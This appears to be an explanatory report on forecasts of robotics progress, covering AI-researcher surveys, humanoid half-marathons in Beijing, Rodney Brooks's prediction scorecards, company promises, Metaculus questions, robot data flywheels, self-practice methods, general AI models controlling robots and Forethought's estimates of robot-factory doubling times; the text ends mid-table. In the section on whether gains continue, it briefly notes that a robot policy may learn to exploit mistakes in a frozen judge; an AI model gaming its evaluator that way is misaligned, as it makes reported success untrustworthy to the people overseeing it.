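The laundry forecast was probably too early, even by the survey's definition of "feasible". In the 2023 version of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps some lab could have folded laundry in 2022 but chose to work on other things. Nobody can disprove this, which is a weakness of the question. But several well-funded companies have since worked on laundry for years, so a lack of interest was probably not the only obstacle in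 2022.

### Did a robot win the race?

The evidence for the race comes from two half-marathons for humanoids in Beijing. In April 2025, Tiangong Ultra won the first in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of the 20 teams finished, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. (Another ECNS report gives it as 56:42, which the robot also beat.)

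At their average paces, the 2025 winner would cover 5 km in 38 minutes and the 2026 winner in just under 12 minutes. The human record for that distance on a track is a little over 12.5 minutes.

However, no robot has run the exact race in the survey. The humanoids ran the same route as the humans but in separate lanes. The fastest man that day took 1 hour, 7 minutes and 47 seconds, so the world's best runners were not competing. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reports that the winning robot hit a barricade during the final sprint, fell, and finished only after staff adjusted it. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) says the rules allowed teams to pick their robots up after a crash.

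These objections seem fairly minor for a 5 km race, because the robot had already run much farther when it fell. Later results also suggest that its speed was not a one-off. At a robot competition in August, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* in a Chinese state newspaper (Global Times, 2026). If the milestone was met in April 2026, the 2016 forecast was about two years too late.

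The scoring rules affected the results in Beijing. About 40% of the robots found their own way, and people steered the rest by remote control. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, faster than the official winner. But the organisers multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, which made it 57 minutes and 59 seconds. The penalty changed the robot's time from nine minutes faster than the human record to 39 seconds slower.

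The winning speed more than tripled in a year, but as with the desert races, one earlier result isn't enough to establish a trend. The number of teams also grew about fivefold, to more than 100. A forecaster who had closely studied the 2025 race, with its many falls, might well have given a robot little chance of beating the human record the following spring.

### How the dates moved

The later surveys repeated the physical tasks and added a harder one, installing the electrical wiring in a new house. The robot would get a one-sentence description of the job and the information an electrician would have, then no more help. In October 2023, respondents gave robots even odds of doing this within 17 years, or by about 2040. They expected the laundry, LEGO and race tasks to be achieved within ten years.

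Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both, and by one year on average across all 32. Assembling LEGO and folding laundry were among the tasks that moved the most. However, the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. The shift between 2022 and 2023 could suggest that researchers had become too pessimistic about robots, but the longer comparison suggests the opposite.

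Part of that slippage is an artefact of the survey, which kept every task whether or not the researchers thought AI could already do it. People asked how many years a task will take usually name a future date. But the results for whole occupations are harder to explain this way. Truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, which all involve physical work, had later dates than in 2016, while AI researcher had an earlier one.

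The samples for physical tasks can be very small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in one part of a 2019 survey, only four people estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to assemble LEGO. Their answers ranged from 5 to 25 years, with a median of 7.5. The 2023 survey collected around 250 estimates for each task.

The researchers also asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do this for every *occupation*. The figures for December 2024 come from the survey's fourth round, published in September 2026, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises.

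| Survey taken | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but in the latest survey they are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one explanation they offer is that people think of physical work when they picture an occupation but not a task. If so, the earlier dates are partly forecasts about software, and it would be a mistake to read 2042 as the year when robots are likely to wire houses better than electricians.

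The 2023 respondents also named occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, most often in computing and mathematics, science, healthcare, management, and the arts. Construction and repair were not among these five categories, although Erdil's argument about evolution implies that manual work should be among the last to go. AI researchers may see more clearly what makes their own jobs hard because they know those jobs best. Asking roboticists might not have changed the overall dates much, since a 2017 survey that Grace and colleagues cite found a median of 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts for a very similar question.

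### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year. The *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was his seventh update, and the eighth followed in January 2026.

Most of his dates are the earliest he thought something could happen. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

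A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so choosing a later date makes it safer. Brooks will have been right whether affordable home robots arrive in 2036 or 2090. His scorecards are therefore good evidence that many people were too optimistic in 2018, but much weaker evidence that he knows when things will happen.

Brooks may have been too pessimistic about taxis. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo's service seems to have done this years early. Whether it counts depends on how much help a "driverless" car may get from remote staff. In his newer predictions, Brooks names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for self-driving cars (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026*).

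Brooks retired the original tables in mid-2026. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events were left and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He will keep writing the annual reviews, with five predictions that run to January 2036. These are harder to score. For example, he predicts that only Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. If Tesla became a large operator, that would count against him, but he doesn't say how large it would have to be to prove him wrong.

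### What companies promised

Company leaders have usually been wrong in the other direction. The table lists some of the best-known public promises about self-driving cars and humanoids.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford never launched them, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
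| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026 |
| Musk, 2021: a prototype humanoid, probably in 2022 | Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022 |
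| Musk, January 2025: several thousand Optimus humanoids built that year and doing useful things | In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development |

Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis was the furthest off. By September 2026, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor, equivalent to about two miles for each car he promised.

This is not a fair sample, because people remember broken promises better than kept ones. These promises also aren't forecasts in the same sense as the survey answers. A company may announce an ambitious date to attract investors or hurry its engineers, even if its managers privately think the date unlikely, so the date can't be read as the year with a 50% chance of success.

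Musk kept his promise of a prototype but missed a later one, that thousands of the same robot would be doing useful work. Other companies have produced humanoids by the thousands. The Associated Press' *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) reports, citing the research firm Omdia, that AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025. But shipment figures don't show that the robots then did a job more cheaply than a person.

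### What forecasters expect now

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI in April 2026. One asks when commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer without help. In June 2026, the estimate from 19 forecasters was 13 August 2030 (*When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*). When Epoch assessed robots in February, they could do only part of this job, and only in a laboratory. The forecast implies that a commercial robot will be able to do the whole job about four and a half years after that assessment. Forecasters gave the need to place several components with millimetre precision as a reason for delay.

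In July, forecasters on Metaculus also gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be available for $20,000 by 2030. Many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than that, so the answer depends mostly on what counts as "general-purpose" and how well the robot has to learn. The site lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria, the rules that decide the answer, among the reasons to expect a yes. Some of the 74% may therefore reflect a generous reading of the question rather than a belief that a useful household robot is close.

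A third question is how many of several criteria for robots in American homes will be met before 2033. The estimate was 3.71. Counting criteria gives a forecaster credit for partial success, but quite different outcomes could produce the same total.

The best-known Metaculus question about general AI includes a robotics test. To count as the "first general AI system", a single system must pass several tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hardware. A single demonstration is enough. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was October 2032. The median for a "weakly general" system, which doesn't have to assemble anything, was August 2028. The physical task may account for part of the four-year gap, although the other tests are also harder than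 those for the weakly general system.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, leaves robots out of its definition of general AI, which covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. The median expert still expected it much later, in 2050 if it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). We can therefore learn little about robots from the 18-year difference between the two medians. But the panel has made at least one forecast about robots in use. Its median expert expected self-driving cars to make about 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030.

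### Do forecasters err early or late?

Some of the scored forecasts were too early and others too late. Researchers' dates were about two years too late for running, at least two years too early for LEGO, and nearly five years too early so far for laundry. Brooks's date for taxis was probably several years too late. If researchers were well calibrated, about half of all milestones would arrive before the year by which they gave them even odds. One of these three did, but three milestones are too few to show a general bias.

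It may be more useful to sort forecasts by the kind of event they were about. The forecasts that turned out too pessimistic were about running or driving. The clearest cases of forecasts that were too optimistic were about manipulation and wide use. Rintamaki's hopes for the end of 2026 also belong in this group.

A first demonstration needs only one success, perhaps on a course the team has prepared for, but wide use requires reaching the economic threshold and building enough factories. Brooks allowed for this delay by predicting an affordable home robot nine years after a laboratory demonstration. Even nine years may be too short for some technologies, since driverless taxis still serve only some cities two decades after the desert races. A forecaster who expects a robot to do a chore for the first time in 2030 should therefore hesitate to expect it in most homes by 2032.

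The answers to questions about wide use can depend on things other than robots. Metaculus asks in *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* how employment in those jobs will differ from its 2025 level. This avoids disputes about what a robot can do, but employment could fall because of a recession rather than robots, or rise because deliveries are growing faster than robots can replace people. Only 35 people had made a forecast.

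### How much depends on the question

The wording of a question can change people's forecasts more than most news about robots does. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to give a year for each probability gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years. Those asked to give a probability for each year gave answers that implied 34 years, although the two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues average the two results because they do not know which is more accurate.

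Careless reporting can make the answer to even a clearly worded question misleading. LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* recount that the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and that the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ greatly. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

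People can forecast progress quite well when the measure is fixed and the period is short. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate over a year. Those forecasters had a number to predict and recent scores to start from. The laundry question had neither. For example, it could have specified 50 mixed garments from one basket, a time limit taken from real store employees, and an unedited video with no human help. Everyone could then agree now on whether the forecasts were right, though they might still have been wrong by five years.

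## Can the use of robots speed up their own improvement?

Working robots could collect data that makes the next robots better. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), a thesis on robot learning, calls this a "data flywheel". It is much like Pratt's cycle, in which better robots attract more buyers and a larger fleet gathers more experience. Many forecasts assume that robots will keep improving at roughly their recent pace, and they could be badly wrong if this happens.

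### When does the loop accelerate?

Suppose that a robot's failures fall as a power law of the data collected so far, with exponent a, and that this total doubles every T months. After t months the data has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T), so failures have fallen by a factor of 2^(a·t/T). This gives:

time for failures to halve = T ÷ a

If a is 0.3 and T is 10, failures halve every 33 months. A robot that fails at 10% of its attempts today would fail at 5% after 33 months and 2.5% after 66 months.

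The improvement is steady but doesn't accelerate. Even keeping T at 10 months requires a growing fleet, because a fixed fleet adds the same amount of data every month and so takes longer to double the total each time. The loop crosses the self-sustaining threshold only if T shrinks because the robots have improved.

Whether T shrinks depends largely on how strongly buyers respond to reliability. Suppose the number of working robots is proportional to (failure rate)^(−b), where b measures the strength of that response. The fleet then collects data at a rate proportional to D^(a·b), where D is the amount of data collected so far. T shrinks only if a·b is greater than 1. The table uses a = 0.3.

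| b | Growth of the fleet each time failures halve | Time to the next halving, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 5 times as long |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.5 times as long |
| 3.3 | 10 times | The same |
| 4 | 16 times | 0.6 times as long |

The required growth depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.72 for a loosely fitting peg, which means the fleet would need to grow 2.6-fold per halving to keep the pace constant. For a tightly fitting peg, they measured 0.19, which would require 38-fold growth per halving.

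Demand for robots can respond very strongly to reliability near the point where they become worth using, but only for a short time. The hotel laundry's robot reaches that point at 90% success, so going from 88% to 92%, which cuts failures by a third, could take the fleet from a few trial machines to thousands. Data would then arrive much faster for a while, but once most laundries had bought robots, further gains in reliability would lead to few extra sales.

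### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots are very far from having enough data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data. He writes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

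That figure is based on a rate that never rises, so it is more useful as a measure of the shortage than as a forecast. Larger fleets would make up the shortage much sooner if they saved everything they recorded.

| Fleet | Working non-stop | Working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots | 10 years | 30 years |
| 1,000,000 robots | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |

The smaller fleet is about the size of AgiBot and Unitree's combined shipments of general-purpose robots in 2025. If it worked non-stop and doubled in size every year, it would fill the gap in three years instead of ten.

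The estimate of one year's data was soon out of date. Generalist has half a million hours of recordings from people, or about 57 years. Going from 57 years to 100,000 takes 10.8 doublings, or nine years if T is 10 months. With an exponent of 0.3, the extra data would cut failures only about ninefold, for example from 10% to just over 1%. That failure rate might be low enough for folding towels but not for carrying dinner plates unattended every evening.

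Counting hours of data also ignores how varied the data is. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data while its robots sorted more than 100 million packages. That is roughly 520 packages an hour, and Goldberg says the robots drop a few an hour, so they fail less than 1% of the time. But this data would be of limited use to a robot learning to fold a shirt.

Goldberg's solution is to start with narrow jobs such as this one. Companies would combine learning with conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough to sell, then use the data it collects at work to improve it and move into related jobs. Ambi has gone from sorting packages to stacking them, for example, and Waymo from city streets to merging on highways. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but his examples show that companies can use data from working robots to improve them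 and extend them to new tasks.

The evidence doesn't show that robots' improvement accelerates with use. If failures are proportional to distance driven raised to the power −0.3, even the near-tripling of Waymo's driverless distance in the year to June 2026 would reduce them by no more than 28%.

### Do robots need that much data?

Goldberg estimates that YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video. Much of it shows people handling objects, but it is difficult to recover the exact movement of fingers in three dimensions from a flat image. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024), a survey, argues for using such video but acknowledges that these methods remain limited by the amount, quality and variety of the robot data they also need. This is consistent with the Physical Intelligence experiments, in which human recordings helped only after varied training on robots.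 Video may therefore make each hour of robot data more useful without replacing it.

Simulation can produce thousands of years of practice cheaply. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for manipulation. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and changes in friction that are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand whose policy had 13,000 years of simulated experience, but it could unscramble a Rubik's Cube in only about 20% to 60% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021).

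Another reply is that robots don't need as many hours of data as language models. People learn to use their hands in far less than 100,000 years, and a robot policy can start from a model that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions. NVIDIA's *beyond vlas how world action models reshape robot manipulation* compares two policies trained with the same recipe, robot data and computing. One started from a model that had also been trained on action data from several other domains. It succeeded at 36.8% of tasks in RoboLab, a simulated manipulation test, compared with 28.1% for the other. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the policies also differed in their earlier training, so other kinds of action data may have made up for some of the missing robot data.

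### Robots that learn from practice

An hour of a robot's own practice can also improve it more than an hour of demonstrations. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) first trained a model to copy demonstrations and to predict how many steps remained until the robot reached its goal. They then used a frozen copy of the model to score the robot's practice. The robot received a reward whenever a movement reduced the predicted number of steps, and the attempt ended when the prediction fell almost to zero. This meant nobody had to write a separate scoring rule for each task.

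In a simulated test of pushing blocks around a table, this practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75% while adding only 10% to the robot's total time. Using eight times as many demonstrations instead raised it from 45% to 60%. If the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, the exponent is about 0.15, and reaching 75% with demonstrations alone would take roughly 170 times the original number. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two points.

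The method also worked on real robots. Three or four robots practised for about 20 hours under one person's supervision, and their success rate at moving one block to another rose from about 62% to about 87%. The supervisor only had to reset a robot's table if a block fell off or the blocks had not been shuffled for five minutes. In another test, two robots practised pushing a toy banana, which was not in their training data. A badly placed push made the banana spin on the spot. After about eight hours, the robots had learned to push it at the middle or the tips, and their success rate had risen from 63% to 85%.

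Pushing blocks on a table is a forgiving task, because a mistake rarely breaks anything and a camera can see the result. When Ghasemipour and colleagues had a simulated robot insert a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't see whether the peg had gone all the way in. The simulator supplied that information, but a real robot would need another way to get it.

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tested practice on harder jobs with Physical Intelligence's robots. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert took control to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how long the robot would take to finish from any point, and the researchers used its predictions to identify which movements had helped and which had set the robot back. They then retrained the policy on all the movements, each labeled good or bad, and prompted it to produce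 good ones when the robot went back to work.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for difficult laundry and for making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. For a business, the gain in speed may matter more than the gain in reliability. If the towel robot worked twice as fast for the same $6 an hour, each towel would cost 5 cents before counting failures, and the laundry could break even at 80% success instead of 90%. Practice could therefore take a robot past its economic threshold even if its success rate barely changed.

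### Do the gains continue?

Physical Intelligence ran two rounds of robot practice on folding T-shirts and shorts, and two on assembling boxes. Each round of folding consisted of 300 attempts on four robots, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly made the robots faster, and together the two rounds increased successful folds per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

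The gains followed different patterns in the two jobs, and two rounds aren't enough to tell whether they were growing or tapering off. The researchers explain the apparent acceleration in box assembly by saying that such a long task needed more data before it improved. They also started every round from the same pretrained model to stop errors from building up, so in the second round the robot had more experience to learn from but was no better at learning.

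Ghasemipour and colleagues stopped their simulated runs when success levelled off, and report that continuing to practise after success peaks can make the robot worse. They don't know why, but one possibility is that the policy learns to exploit mistakes in the judge, which stays frozen while the policy changes.

Human labour is another constraint. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people to judge attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. To get ten times as much practice, a company would need many more workers as well as more robots, unless it could automate those jobs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists further constraints, including hardware costs, sensor drift, and rare but severe failures. Such failures would make practising with glassware expensive.

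The loop can sustain itself only if practice at one job also makes the next job easier to learn. Ghasemipour and colleagues have preliminary evidence of this. Their robots practised moving one block to another, and seemed to improve at other instructions too, such as moving a block to a particular spot. These tasks are very similar, so the result doesn't show that practice with towels would help a robot with dishes.

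Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, propose a way to measure the effect directly. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a few demonstrations into skills, which it stores in a library and checks after each use. The model never changes. They hypothesize that the error on related future tasks and the human time needed to teach one will each fall as a power law of the robot's reusable experience. If teaching time did fall, a company could move into new jobs more cheaply, and the fleet might respond more to each improvement. The system succeeded at 99.9% of tasks in a standard simulated test and 92.4% in a harder version, but those scores don't test the hypothesis. Even if it is right, error and teaching time will fall more slowly as experience grows.

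### Help from outside robotics

Robots could also improve without collecting any data if AI developed for other purposes learned to control them. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later blamed a shortage of robot data. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company formed another team in 2024 and disbanded it in November 2026. OpenAI said that general-purpose models such as Astra had turned out to apply directly to robots, so it moved the researchers to its main research team.

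The decision alone is not very strong evidence, because OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs. The test results are better evidence. In *Astranomy*, Nvidia researchers Yang, Khetan and Zhang had Astra control simulated robots without training on robot data. The figures below come from unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

| Policy | Success on RoboLab |
|---|---|
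| Astra, working in a continuous session with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex | 74.8% |
| Astra, choosing movements directly | 66.3% |
| Best specialised robot model on the public leaderboard | 51.0% |
| Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 28.0% |

The 51.0% comes from the leaderboard, not from Nvidia's own runs. Astra's score also depends on its budget for each task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% on the same benchmark with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much.

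The data-loop model gives some idea of the size of this jump. π0.5 failed at 72% of the tasks and Astra at 25%, so π0.5 failed nearly three times as often. With an exponent of 0.3, lowering π0.5's failure rate to Astra's would take about 33 times as much robot data, or just over four years if the data doubled every 10 months. A company that switched models could get the same improvement without those years of data collection, at least in simulation. It could also keep using the robots it already owned, because the improvement is in software.

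Such a jump could probably make robots as capable as they are under human control. A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so an AI system at least as good as people should be able to do the same. This fits Tedrake's view that existing hardware is very capable when a person controls it. Some limits would remain, because a better model can't make a robot's hand stronger. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, according to the magazine, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand 4 kg.

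Astra is currently too slow and expensive for most work. When it controlled the robots directly, it took about 18.6 seconds per decision, while Physical Intelligence's practised robots receive new commands 50 times a second. Processing cost $1.96 per successful task, or $36.40 in the more accurate Codex sessions. A worker folds a towel for 15 cents, so even with the cheaper method, processing alone would have to become 13 times cheaper to match that.

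Astra also has trouble with contact. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra followed navigation instructions with 92% success but struggled to coordinate a hand's fingers when it controlled them directly. Working with π0.5, it succeeded at 48% of a set of gripper tasks.

Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University thinks small, specialised models that run on the robot will still have a role, because a large language model is slow and needs a constant connection to a remote server. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) also quotes Tedrake, who now runs a robotics company, as saying that robotics companies have robots in factories and other workplaces, while AI laboratories do not. The data from those robots may still be valuable even if a general model ends up giving the instructions.

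Together, the two kinds of model could speed up the data loop. Nie and colleagues suggest that a slow agent could work out how to do an unfamiliar task, and its verified attempts could then train a fast policy. The agent might also judge attempts and tell the robot how to reset the scene, taking over much of the work people did in the Physical Intelligence experiments. T could then shrink without an enormous rise in demand, because each robot would produce more useful data.

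Computing shouldn't be the main obstacle. The largest manipulation models use about 1% as much training computation as leading models in other fields, according to Epoch AI research cited in multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. If a new source of data appeared, a wealthy company could use about 100 times as much computation for training without waiting for better chips.

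### How far can AI speed up robotics research?

AI can also help by doing some of the engineering. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. One team could use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. With four people on each team, chance differences between the teams could explain some of the gap.

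In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, program a robot dog on its own. The model was about 20 times faster than the best human team using the older Claude, according to Anthropic's summary, reposted in Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026). The dog still failed to fetch the ball.

If programming becomes 20 times faster but the rest of the work takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by much less. It becomes not quite twice as fast if programming took half the time, and about seven times as fast if programming took 90% of the time. Most of the remaining time then goes into building the robot, running it and finding out what went wrong.

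A company can test a better AI researcher entirely on computers, but it has to test a better robot policy on robots. Inference Magazine thinks this will limit even very powerful AI. As a rule of thumb, showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row. At two minutes per attempt, that would take one robot 100 hours.

A hundred robots could do that test in an hour, so a larger fleet speeds up research as well as data collection, which is another way use could shorten T. A larger fleet helps much less with hardware. The magazine's example is testing how a new touch sensor holds up to a month of intense use. A company could test a hundred sensors at once, but the test would still take a month. If the design then had to change, the company would need to build new sensors and start again. Better simulations might reduce the number of designs that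 reach this stage, but engineers would first need data from real wear to know whether the simulations were right.

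## How fast could robots multiply once they can do most physical work?

A company can send better control software to all its robots overnight, but it has to build each new robot. So even after robots can do most physical work, their numbers may limit how quickly they change the economy. If robots also built robots, those numbers could grow very fast, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that they would. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the methods and conclusions.

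### Three stages

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It divides the process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It tells each of them how to do the job better and plans the work of the whole factory. Forethought guesses that workers could become twice as productive, that better organisation could triple what firms produce, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold rise in physical output. This may count some gains twice, because the best firms probably produce more partly because they have better workers. The rise would also happen only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

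In the second stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make every machine they use. Many of the first robots would probably be humanoids, because existing equipment is designed for the human body.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. Smaller things can reproduce faster. Some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that machines able to rebuild a modern economy might eventually double in days or weeks. The organisms are fairly weak evidence for this, because they only have to reproduce themselves, not everything else in an economy.

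Forethought expects physical growth to start later than rapid growth in AI software, because mental tasks are easier to automate. Companies have far more data on them, and software doesn't deal with friction or broken parts. Forethought also expects physical growth to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, while robot technology may take one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model almost immediately, but making millions of robots would take years.

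### How long factories take to reproduce themselves

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

For US manufacturing in 2022, it uses $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which gives about two years. Both figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts value added at $2.67 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, puts the capital of nondurable-goods manufacturers alone at $2.8 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out in the division. (Forethought's summary table also prints the ratios for both methods upside down, but its calculations use them correctly.)

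Forethought then shortens the two years to one or less, mainly because it thinks AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive. Forethought leaves labour out of the calculation, despite putting it at very roughly half the cost, but expects running the factories day and night to make up for this. Half is a reasonable guess, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* (2026) puts manufacturing pay in 2022 at $1.02 trillion, or 38% of value added, before benefits such as health insurance.

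The formula overestimates the doubling time by assuming that new machines sit idle until the whole stock has doubled. If they started work at once, growth would compound and the doubling would take 1.4 years. But the formula also leaves out a factor that would slow growth. About half of the capital belongs to industries that make nondurable goods such as food, chemicals and fuel, and their factories can't switch to making machine tools.

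### How long a robot takes to earn its own cost

The second method starts from a hypothetical in which humanoids that can do any manual job appear tomorrow, at $100,000 each. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours as the average worker and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months.

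Forethought gives two reasons why doubling would take longer. One is that the $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory, because manufacturers spread a factory's cost over many years, perhaps ten. If the number of robots doubles every D years, they have to pay for new factories within D years instead of ten, which multiplies that part of the cost by 10/D. In the extreme case, the factory accounts for the whole $100,000:

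240,000 × D = 100,000 × (10 ÷ D)

This gives a doubling time of just over two years. If the factory accounts for only a fifth of the robot's cost, the doubling time is about 1.1 years.

The other reason is that building quickly costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but companies would have to build factories in weeks to double the number of robots in five months. These two corrections raise the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Forethought then suggests that half of a robot's cost may be human mental work, which AI could do very cheaply, and lowers its estimate to about a year or less.

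It gives this method less weight than the first, and the uncertain price of a capable robot is a good reason to. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) lists entry-level humanoids at $8,000 to $10,000. At $10,000, the basic calculation gives a payback time of 15 days, but these robots are for simple tasks and couldn't do $240,000 of work a year. Nobody knows the price of a robot that could. The method also assumes that a robot works three times as many hours as a person, which is optimistic for current hardware. If a robot has to spend 40% of its time cooling down, the best case for Unitree's G1, it works only 1.8 times as many.

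Forethought estimates in its main text that the first doubling would take on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The one-year figure is therefore best treated as a rough central guess.

### Why later doublings could be shorter

As an industry produces more, it usually finds cheaper ways to make its product. Forethought assumes that when robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. It found that production must double about 3 times to halve costs in the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries and 2 to 10 times in energy. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that one doubling of production halves the cost of robots, but it did not publish its raw data. Forethought settles on 1 to 5 doublings.

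The table applies those figures to a first doubling of one year. Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about 1,000.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |
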